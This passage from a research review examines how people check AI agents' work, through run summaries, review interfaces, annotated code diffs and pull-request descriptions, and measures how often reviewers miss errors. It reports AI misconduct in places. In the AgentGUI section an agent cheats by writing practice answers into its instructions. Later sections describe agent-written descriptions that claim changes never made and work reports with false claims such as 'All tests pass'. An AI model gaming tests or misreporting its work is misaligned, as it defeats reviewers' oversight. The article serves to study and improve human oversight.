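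Participants had a record of every action, but many found it wordy and repetitive, and several concentrated on the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Participants also disagreed about the right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. A summary can show the reviewer that there is a choice to make, though it can't settle which option is right.

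### Three ways to condense a run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also say there wasn't enough information to tell, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The full record of the run was always available.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as a sequence of boxes. For the aquarium question, these might include opening the ticket page, finding the price of a pass and calculating the difference. The citation design was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick next to each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. All three designs could mention the family's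 residency, but only the specification always had a place for it.

| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People judged answers most accurately with the specification, but they took about a third longer. Compared with the flowchart, it added 2.2 minutes per answer and raised the share of wrong answers that people judged correctly by 26 percentage points. If one answer in ten is wrong, a reviewer using the specification would catch one more error in about every 38 reviews, which would take about 86 more minutes in total. The specification would be worth using if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than losing those 86 minutes.

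These figures are too uncertain to base a product choice on, though. The percentages for wrong answers come from about 23 judgements per design, so the gap between the flowchart and the specification is only six judgements. Each design was also tested with a different set of three questions, and the flowchart may have had harder ones. The times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, which people don't normally do when they check an agent's work.

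It is also unclear how much of the specification's accuracy came from the summary itself. Participants consulted the full record eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some complained that the list of requirements felt disconnected from what the agent had done, which may have helped them if it led them to check the full record.

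### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. One wrote that the overall process looked "quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. This is understandable, since we usually assume that a colleague who describes a sensible method carried it out properly, even if we didn't watch.

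An agent can follow a sensible method and still make a mistake within one of the steps. A careful person would answer the aquarium question the same way, by looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the price of the passes. But the agent guessed the youth price and made an assumption about residency during the "look up the ticket prices" step. A flowchart shows that step as a single box, which looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up.

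A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 80% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of error from 20% to about 17%, which is too small a drop to justify stopping the review.

A list of the agent's steps can still help people quickly notice that a step is missing. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, which was one of the criteria. The list is much less useful for spotting a step that the agent took but got wrong.

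Some participants also accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material for each criterion, and several didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had more than one. Another participant pointed out that citations encourage readers to check the answer only against sources the agent chose.

### A faster interface that exposed no more errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of the specification while connecting it to the agent's process. Their new interface put the requirements and assumptions below the full record of the run and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a version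 of the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new one. Individual times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds, so the 41-second gap was about two-thirds of the spread. After a correction for small samples, *g* was −0.65, negative because participants took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

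The saving covers only the cases in which participants found the error. Over all answers, the average time fell from 233 seconds to 221, a small effect of −0.29. Even for the errors that participants found, the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving.

The effect on accuracy was 0.18, which amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages also make it possible to work out where the two extra judgements came from:

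| Result | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 out of 7 | 4.71 out of 7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 out of 7 | 4.82 out of 7 |

Participants found the same number of errors with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more right answers, which saves some unnecessary work but doesn't reduce the expected loss from missed errors.

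The change in confidence is more worrying. When participants missed an error, they were more than a point more confident with the new interface than with the old one, a large effect of 0.85. With the old interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. Reviewers who recheck answers when they feel doubtful would have lost a useful warning.

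With only 11 missed errors per interface, the size of this effect is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88). A plausible explanation for it is that the green ticks made the agent's mistakes more convincing. The researchers filled in the requirements from the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick that looked like the result of an independent check.

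People made the summaries in the second and third studies by hand, and an automatic system would probably add errors of its own. Participants in the third study could browse the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Ordinary users are less likely to redo the work for something unimportant, so they might miss more than 11 errors in 24.

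### The same pattern with live web pages

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried to make checking more active. Their system picks out the web pages an agent relied on and rebuilds them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit correctly applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. The process was again sensible except for one detail, and the highlighted search box gives the reviewer a good chance of seeing the mistake.

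Fourteen participants checked eight answers from an agent, half of them wrong, and had to correct the wrong ones. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat interface with links to sources for the other four. Both interfaces included a full record of the agent's steps.

When participants ended up with a correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They corrected 68% of the wrong answers with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. Overall accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but chance could easily explain the increase. Average confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

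Participants saved time partly by doing less independent checking. They completed half of their successful checks without leaving HANSEL, compared with 5% for the ordinary interface, where they often repeated the search in their own browser. Some mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly. Accuracy didn't fall, so much of the skipped work was probably unnecessary. But HANSEL's extraction step missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, and a reviewer who never leaves the interface is less likely to notice the missing pages.

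Even without a summary, people can miss errors and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants used a coding agent to write single functions, some of which had defects that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions said that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants still failed to resolve the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence as 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. The passing checks seem to have reassured people much as the green ticks did.

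### Understanding a run and judging it

Two other studies have encouraging results, but they mostly measured how well reviewers understood what the agent did. A reviewer who understands this may still not realise that the result is wrong.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's reasoning, tool use, files and timing in separate views. Eight participants answered factual questions about agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. In these runs, the agent had either trained an image classifier or improved the instructions for a medical question-answering system. Each participant used AgentGUI for one run and a standard dashboard with the same kinds of information for another.

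Participants answered questions faster and more accurately with AgentGUI than with the dashboard, averaging 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and getting 93% right instead of 80%. One dashboard score of 50% accounts for some of the accuracy gap. Without it, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

But the accuracy score measures how well participants found facts. In one run, the agent wrote the answers to the practice questions directly into its instructions, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. A reviewer might find both scores within seconds and still not realise that the agent had cheated. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would accept the work, or how much they trusted it, so the study can't show whether AgentGUI prevents overreliance.

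*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs. An agent worked unattended on research questions from 14 researchers, for an average of 84 minutes per run. Each run produced about 170 items, mostly papers the agent had found, along with hypotheses, experiments and findings. Each researcher reviewed one run in a standard chat window with a document viewer and another in Atlas, which also shows the agent's decisions as a branching tree, including the directions it postponed or ruled out.

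Participants felt they understood the agent's decisions much better with Atlas, giving it a median rating of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the standard interface. They also reported a lower workload, and all 14 felt more confident about what to do next. The standard interface's log contained the same rejected options, but participants had trouble finding them. Information that is hard to find in a long log may therefore help a reviewer little more than information the agent left out.

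However, Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the runs, not whether their understanding was correct. Such ratings can be misleading, since confidence rose in the earlier experiments without a matching rise in detected errors. Some of the decisions that Atlas shows, such as the choice of a narrow scoring method, would clearly help people find errors. Others would be easy to miss in a tree of research directions. In interviews before the study, one researcher said they had discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another had confirmed that the agent followed the plan but later found that a mistake in carrying it out had affected the result.

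Atlas exposed an error in one reported case. Six participants continued using it for about a week, and one of them read a chat summary that implied an experiment had run successfully, but the tree in Atlas showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A single case can't show how often reviewers would catch such an error.

### Run length

None of these experiments compared the review of shorter and longer runs, which would be the most direct test of whether review effort stays flat as runs get longer. The AgentGUI runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, but the researchers compared interfaces. Everyone in the Atlas study had 20 minutes to review a run, so review time couldn't increase with length. The web runs from which Zhang and colleagues chose their tasks averaged only about 12 steps. Two annotators judged that about three of those steps were needed to check the answer,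 which is encouraging for summaries, but the number might be much larger in a run of 1,600 actions.

A better experiment would have reviewers check runs of 100, 400 or 1,600 actions on similar tasks, give them no time limit, and record the review time and the errors missed. Some runs of each length should contain a single planted error, to show whether errors are harder to find in longer runs. In the others, the number of errors should grow with the length of the run, as it probably would in practice.

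For now, the closest evidence comes from 12 researchers who described their own work to Suh and colleagues before the Atlas study. One, whose runs typically took between 5 and 30 minutes, spent 30 minutes to an hour making sense of the results. Two others, whose runs took at least four or five hours and sometimes more than 19, spent two hours or more. Their runs were at least eight times as long, and they spent at least twice as long reviewing them. These are rough estimates from people in different fields, who were reading figures and other outputs as well as summaries, but review time clearly rose with run length among these three.

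## Experiments with condensed and annotated code diffs

Code reviewers have a diff as well as a summary, and a tool can reorganise or annotate the diff so that they need to read less of it closely. This helps most when a run leaves a lot of changed code, which not all long runs do.

### When a longer run means a longer diff

As in the cost model, the length of a diff depends on the net change to the files. Suppose an agent fixes a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge a customer twice. The fix changes 12 lines, whether the agent took 300 or 1,200 actions to find the cause.

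A second agent adds a loyalty scheme to the shop. After 300 actions, it has written a page where customers can see their points. After 1,200, it has also written the rules for spending points, the code that handles refunds and a monthly email. Nearly all of this code stays in the project, so the diff grows with the run.

A realistic size for the smaller loyalty scheme is 350 lines added and 26 deleted, the medians for 131 patches written by a coding agent and collected in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The table assumes that the diff grows in proportion to the run, that a reviewer reads ten lines a minute, and that a tool marks the five most important regions, each 20 lines long.

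| Run | Changed lines | Time to read them all | Share inside the five regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge, 300 or 1,200 actions | 12 | about a minute | all |
| Loyalty scheme, 300 actions | 376 | 38 minutes | 27% |
| Loyalty scheme, 1,200 actions | 1,504 | 2.5 hours | 7% |

A reviewer who read only the marked regions of the loyalty scheme would finish in ten minutes however long the run was, but the unread part would grow from 276 lines to 1,404 as the run got longer. Using only five marks has the same weakness as a summary with room for four decisions, because both leave out more of a longer run.

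Large changes seem to be getting more common. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 60% of reviewers said they saw oversized changes more often than before code authors used AI, and 13% said less often.

### Grouping the changes

A patch often serves several purposes. In a simplified example from Jiang and colleagues, a patch changes how much detail a program logs and switches its default storage system. Their tool, RucTangle, splits such patches into an ordered series of commits that a reviewer can read one at a time.

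A model first sorts the edits by purpose, puts the groups in order and writes a message for each. Software then applies the groups one by one and, after each, checks that the project's tests still load. In the example, switching the storage system takes two edits, one to the list of available systems and one to the default choice. If the tool puts them in separate commits, the program looks for a system that isn't on its list and fails. When this kind of failure occurs, RucTangle reorders the groups, has the model revise them, or merges neighbouring groups.

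RucTangle divided the 131 patches into a median of eight commits each, and the code loaded after every commit. The final code was identical to the agent's original patch, so grouping lost no lines. *Atomizer* (2026) also groups edits by their inferred purpose, but in the same test, about a quarter of its commit series contained a commit after which the code failed to load.

Jiang and colleagues cite some evidence that grouping helps people. In a controlled study by Tao and Kim, participants answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it in separate groups. Jiang and colleagues themselves tested only agents. One model repaired 31.3% of faulty patches with RucTangle's commits and 26.9% without them, although with the commits it also received the result of an automatic search for the one that caused the fault. In one attempt, a misleading commit message made an agent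 keep doubting a correct repair. The messages are a model's interpretation of the code, so they could mislead a human reviewer too.

A tool can also group code without inferring its purpose. In *CG-Diff*, Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) put functions that call each other side by side, even when the functions are in different files. They examined 110 cases in which a reader needed to see one changed function to understand another, and in 58 the two were in different files. Seven developers tried the interface, and several found it easier to get an overview and move around the change. One felt some edits were missing, because the tool attaches code outside functions to whichever function uses it most. The study did not measure review time or defects found.

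### Intent, drift and spotlight at Meta

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, ARCTIC, which is meant to show what the developer wanted, whether the agent did it, and where a person should look.

A model infers the intent of a change from the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title and description, and any plans or linked tasks, without seeing the code. It is meant to identify the reason for the change, such as stopping a program from hanging, rather than describe the edit, such as adding a five-second time limit.

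In a second step, a model receives the code change without the conversation or description and lists what the code does. Another model compares this list with the developer's intent and gives a drift score from 0 to 100. A score of up to 10 means that the agent did everything the developer wanted and added nothing harmful. A score above 75 means that it met none of the goals or did serious damage, such as deleting a feature. Extra changes that the scoring model rates as beneficial don't raise the score.

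In the invoice example, the intent would be to keep customers with accented names in the export, and the code would appear to do that, so the drift score would probably be close to zero. But ARCTIC leaves the agent's tool calls out of the conversation when it infers the intent, and the new library isn't in the code change. The comparison would miss the library unless the agent mentioned it elsewhere.

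Finally, a component called Spotlight proposes regions that need human attention. A second pass discards proposals that fail any of five tests, including whether the claim is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept it. Spotlight then ranks the rest by severity. It focuses on correctness, security and performance, partly because only 2% of the comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer were about security, compared with 19% of those from human reviewers.

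| Part of ARCTIC | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 121 AI-generated changes | 88% of the predicted intents matched a human annotation, and the system found 88% of the annotated ones |
| Drift | 118 changes scored by people | 64% in the correct one of five bands, with an average error of 10 points |
| Spotlight | 208 changes with a known problem | At least one of the top five findings was at a real defect in 9.8% of changes |

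The drift score worked well at the extremes, and its errors were usually off by only one band. But it put just 16 of the 45 changes with moderate or significant drift in the correct band. Reviewers would most want help with these cases, since a developer can often see without a score that an agent has done nothing they asked for.

In nine out of ten changes with a known problem, none of Spotlight's top five findings was in the right place, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read only the marked regions. Meta's existing AI reviewer did worse, finding the right place in 3% of changes. Spotlight's result probably understates its usefulness, because some of its other findings may have been real defects that no human reviewer had reported.

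Spotlight was better at judging whether a change needed any comment. It flagged 58% of the changes with known problems, up from 24% for the existing reviewer. But the published averages imply that it also flagged about 38% of the 90 clean changes, compared with about 5% for the existing reviewer. If one change in ten has a problem, a change that Spotlight doesn't flag still has about a 7% chance of containing one.

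Meta lets some authors approve their own changes when the drift score is low and Spotlight marks nothing. By the time of the paper, Maddila and colleagues had attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes, but engineers had reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Engineers revert changes for various reasons, but the higher rate makes the lack of attributed defects less reassuring, especially since a defect counts only after someone traces it to a change.

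The drift score may also have influenced authors, since those who saw it reduced their drift by 5.76 points more between versions than those who didn't. But authors chose whether to use the new interface, and the same scoring system measured the improvement, so some may have learned how to lower the score rather than how to get closer to what they wanted. The rollout did not measure how much time reviewers saved.

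### AI patches that slowed reviewers down

An earlier randomized trial at Meta did measure time, but it tested patches rather than summaries. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that takes a reviewer's comment on a colleague's code and writes a patch to make the requested change. For five weeks in late 2024, they compared reviews that showed these patches with reviews that did not.

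Changes spent 5.5% longer in review when the patches were visible. Reviewers also spent more time looking at each change (5.5% more in the paper's text, 6.7% more in its results table). The tool was meant to help the author, but reviewers felt they had to check every patch before approving the change.

The researchers then collapsed the patches by default for reviewers but still showed them in full to authors. In a second trial, time in review was 0.42% higher with the tool and viewing time was 1.24% higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Authors accepted almost the same share of patches as before, so they lost little from the change.

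Text or code that an AI adds to a review gives the reviewer more to read, unless it lets them skip something else. A careful reviewer has good reason to read a patch because it may end up in the project. A summary can replace some reading, so the 5.5% increase doesn't predict a summary's effect. It is more relevant to risk labels and comments placed beside the code, which add reading without removing any.

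The 5.5% increase was also small, adding less than a minute to a 15-minute review. That extra time would be worthwhile if it prevented a serious error, but the trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more defects.

### Reviews that started from an AI's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured both time and defects in an experiment for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer had no existing review to start from. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated. In the rest, the developer started from a review that the researchers had prepared, which correctly listed every planted issue but was presented as the work of an AI.

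| Result | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Typical share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average number of those issues kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
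| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The supplied reviews saved no time. They may have added some, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Even a perfect list took time to read and check against the code.

The averages suggest that the developers looked beyond the locations on the list, since they added about 4.7 issues of their own to GPT-4's review and 5.6 to the complete one. But few of the additions to GPT-4's review were planted issues. GPT-4 had already identified an average of 42% of the planted issues, and the typical final review included 50%. Most of the extra issues that GPT-4 contributed were minor.

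The lists also made the reviews more alike. Each developer commented on roughly the same number of lines with or without GPT-4's review, but those who started from it covered 23% fewer distinct lines as a group. That weakens the case for a second reviewer, who is useful partly because they notice different things. However, comments don't show everything the developers checked, since they may have read other lines carefully and seen nothing wrong.

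Even the order of files can affect what people notice. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the review. A tool that ranks code by risk therefore influences which errors people find, even if it shows all the code.

### What later work adds

Researchers still treat the 2024 result as current. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites it as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. No close replication with a newer model has turned up, so it is unclear whether better reviews would now save time.

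In tests, automatic reviewers still fall well short of the complete review in the experiment. According to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems catch about a third of known defects, although two of the three setups tested did not let the model run the code. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer who finds its comments reliable could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code it didn't comment on is fine.

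Labels can change how long people look at code without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people. When a label attributed a passage to an AI, participants looked at it for up to 60% longer. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, was about the same. The passages contained planted faults, but the researchers did not assess how many of these faults participants found.

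Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people an AI review only after they have inspected the code themselves, but developers may not want to work that way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found in a field experiment at the company WirelessCar that developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first rather than ask for help as needed, though this depended on how well they knew the code.

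### AI-written descriptions of changes

The largest study of AI-written descriptions, *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024), examined early use of GitHub's Copilot for Pull Requests, which could add a summary of a change or a walkthrough with links to the relevant code. It compared 18,256 pull requests that used the tool in 2023 with 54,188 from the same group of projects that didn't. After statistical adjustment, those with AI-written text closed an average of 19.3 hours sooner and were 1.57 times as likely to be merged.

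Most of those 19.3 hours can't be reading time, because they are measured from when the pull request opens to when it closes, including nights, weekends and waiting. Developers also chose when to use the tool, and they may have used it more for changes that were easy to approve. Faster merging would be useful if reviewers understood the code sooner, but harmful if they relied on the description and skipped the code. The study can't show which happened because it did not measure defects.

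No trial found so far has given reviewers AI-written descriptions or guided walkthroughs and measured both their review time and the defects they caught. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on review interfaces that would measure time, mental workload and whether people check the AI's output before acting on it. Such experiments should also plant defects in the code, because a tool can save time by making reviewers less careful.

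In a small experiment by Hanam and others, described by Tufano and colleagues, 11 participants reviewed code faster and found more bugs when they used a tool that analyses which other parts of a program a change affects. A possible reason is that the tool gave them information they would otherwise have had to work out themselves, whereas a list of suspected problems gave reviewers more claims to check.

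## Pull request and company records of description accuracy and review time

Public code repositories store each pull request's description and diff, along with the times it was opened and accepted or closed. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of agent-written descriptions with the code and see what happened to each change. Company records show whether the extra code from agents becomes finished software. But neither kind of record shows what the reviewer read.

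### Descriptions that clash with the code

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) checked 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. They flagged 406 (1.7%) because the description was highly inconsistent with the code.

The researchers couldn't read them all, so a simple program scored each one from 0 to 1 on three points. It checked whether the length of the description suited the amount of changed code, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task:

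score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. Suppose an agent writes that it fixed a bug and added tests, but the diff contains no test files. If the description scores 0.9 for length, 0.2 for file types and 0.8 for task type, the total is 0.59 and the program flags it. If the agent had added a useless test, the file-type score might be 1 and the total 0.91, and the program would miss the problem because it doesn't check what the code does.

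To set the threshold and test the program, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests, spread across agents, task types and scores. They later added 374 that the program had flagged, for a total of 974. They found a partial or clear mismatch in 432 of these (44%), but that share can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are, because they had deliberately added suspicious cases.

In the sample of 600, the program found 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of the pull requests it flagged were clear mismatches. These rates imply that it caught 23, missed 19 and raised eight false alarms. The true figure for the whole collection is probably higher than 1.7%, though it could be lower, since about a quarter of the 406 flagged pull requests may be false alarms. If the sample's rates held for the whole collection, it would contain about 406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548 = 550 clear mismatches, or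 2.4%. If the program instead missed 19 in every 569 unflagged pull requests, as it did in the sample, the figure would be 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the sample had more low-scoring pull requests than a random one would. Both estimates leave out partial mismatches, which the researchers counted as aligned for this purpose.

The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of agents. The program flagged 8.7% of pull requests from GitHub Copilot, 4.5% from Cursor and less than 1% from each of Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests in the collection, which lowers the overall rate. The simple average of the five agents' rates is 3.1%.

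Among the 432 partial and clear mismatches, 45.4% of descriptions claimed changes the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. Omissions were the most common mismatch in refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. That is a problem for reviewers, who may read a refactoring less closely because they expect the code to behave the same.

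### Why the rate is so much lower than for work reports

The 1.7% is consistent with the finding that 37% of work reports from real sessions contained an unfaithful claim. Yang and colleagues checked reports against records of the work, so a false "All tests pass" could count towards the 37%, but a comparison with the diff would miss it.

The two studies also set different thresholds. A work report counted toward the 37% if it contained even one unfaithful claim, though the other five might be accurate. Gong and colleagues looked for descriptions that failed to match the change as a whole, so their figure measures how often a description is about something quite different from the code. Their program could easily overlook a single false sentence. The agents also differed, since Claude Code wrote most of the work reports but only 220 of the pull requests.

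### What happened to the mismatched pull requests

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers noticed the bad descriptions and lost trust in the code, but most of the gap comes from Copilot. The acceptance rates that Gong and colleagues give for each agent make it possible to separate it from the rest:

| Agents | Flagged pull requests accepted | Others accepted |
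|---|---|---|
| All five | 28.3% of 406 | 80.0% of 22,841 |
| Copilot | 3.4% of 234 | 59.4% of 2,441 |
| The other four | 62.2% of 172 | 82.5% of 20,400 |

Excluding Copilot's pull requests shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. Many of the flagged Copilot pull requests may have been drafts that the agent never finished. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer who closes an empty pull request may not have been misled by its description, since there was nothing to accept.

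Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours if they were flagged, compared with 16.0 if they were not. The flagged average is based on only 115 pull requests, and a few very slow ones raise it considerably. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of them and averages about 34 hours, so the other three must have taken about five weeks each. In the same breakdown, the average for unflagged pull requests is about 13 hours. The delay was clearest for Codex, at 38.6 hours compared with 5.7. Flagged pull requests were faster than unflagged ones for Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, but these three agents had only 14 flagged pull requests between them.

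Gong and colleagues describe the difference as around 40 wasted hours per pull request. But those hours include waiting, and the flagged pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the rest. Mismatched descriptions were still associated with lower acceptance and slower merging after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Bad descriptions may cause some of the delay, or agents may write worse descriptions when their code is worse.

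### Similar meaning is weak evidence of accuracy

More reassuringly, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* that agents' descriptions were, on average, more similar to their diffs than people's were. They studied 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people, using a language model to turn each description and each diff into a vector (a long list of numbers). The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929 with one model, CodeBERT, and 0.825 and 0.782 with another, GraphCodeBERT.

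These scores mostly show that the two texts cover similar subject matter. "Raises the login limit from 10 attempts to 100" and "lowers the login limit from 100 attempts to 10" share nearly all their words and should score almost the same against a given diff, although only one can be true. A description can also score high without mentioning one dangerous line out of 300.

It is also hard to tell whether 0.936 is high. Half of the agents' CodeBERT scores fell between 0.914 and 0.961, and even the lowest was 0.72. If descriptions paired with unrelated diffs also averaged 0.9, the score would be almost useless to a reviewer, but Ogenrwot and Businge did not report that comparison. Gong and colleagues tried to detect mismatched descriptions with a similarity score from a different model. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and among the 600 they had read, only 8.3% of those it flagged were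 clear mismatches.

Ogenrwot and Businge also included only accepted pull requests. Both studies drew on the same public collection, AIDev, and 291 of the 406 pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged were never accepted, so restricting the comparison to accepted work would exclude most of the worst descriptions. The result still suggests that agents' descriptions of accepted changes are about as relevant to the code as people's, but a reviewer can't use it to identify which sentences in a description are accurate.

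### What a useful description contains

An accurate description can still leave out what a reviewer needs. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) collected eight elements that guidelines recommend including in a description and looked for six of them in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. The records date from 2019 or earlier, so people wrote the descriptions without coding agents.

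The element most consistently linked to acceptance was a request for a particular kind of feedback, which appeared in only 16.2% of pull requests. It was associated with 64% to 72% higher odds of acceptance. If maintainers normally accept 80% of pull requests, the odds are 4 to 1, and raising them by 72% gives 6.9 to 1, or a probability of 87%. An explanation of the code changes was associated with 12% to 21% higher odds, which would raise the same 80% to about 82% or 83%.

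After the researchers adjusted for other factors, pull requests took longer to close if the description stated the purpose, explained the code, linked to a related issue or asked for particular feedback. None of the six description elements studied was associated with a significantly shorter time. This is probably partly because people write fuller descriptions for complicated changes, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for that. Pull requests that asked for feedback also tended to have longer discussions, which their authors may have wanted.

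An agent could easily make such a request. In the invoice example, it could write, "Please check that the servers have the new version of the text-handling library." This takes a few seconds to read and longer to follow up, but it directs the reviewer to the one fact that the diff doesn't show. The 2019 data don't show whether reviewers would respond to an agent's request as they do to a colleague's. Reviewers would probably learn to ignore a standard request if every agent ended every description with one.

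### More code and slower approval

Company records show what happens when agents produce more changes for people to review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code submissions, calendar entries and progress on tasks.

Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had just adopted them with those that hadn't yet. If average review time rose from 20 hours to 30 at the adopting firms, and from 20 to 21 over the same months at the others, the researchers would attribute nine of the ten extra hours to adoption. This assumes that, without adoption, review times would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is plausible if adoption dates depended mostly on how long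 legal and security approval took.

After adopting agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The researchers measured finished work by counting completed projects and resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into use. Neither count rose significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The researchers also checked whether firms were taking on larger tasks, which would make the counts misleading, and found no sign of it.

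Meanwhile, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended with a request for revisions. According to the French news article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, review times rose by 49%. The November update has newer data and larger estimates, which the software writer Chris Woodruff summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026):

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
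|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +14%, borderline significant |

The August version had ruled out a 12% gain in resolved issues, and the new estimate is just above that. The update covers 655 firms and five more months, so the difference may come from the sample, from better agents or from firms learning to use them. "More code but no more software" was a fair summary in August, but the current evidence suggests a modest gain in software, much smaller than the increase in code.

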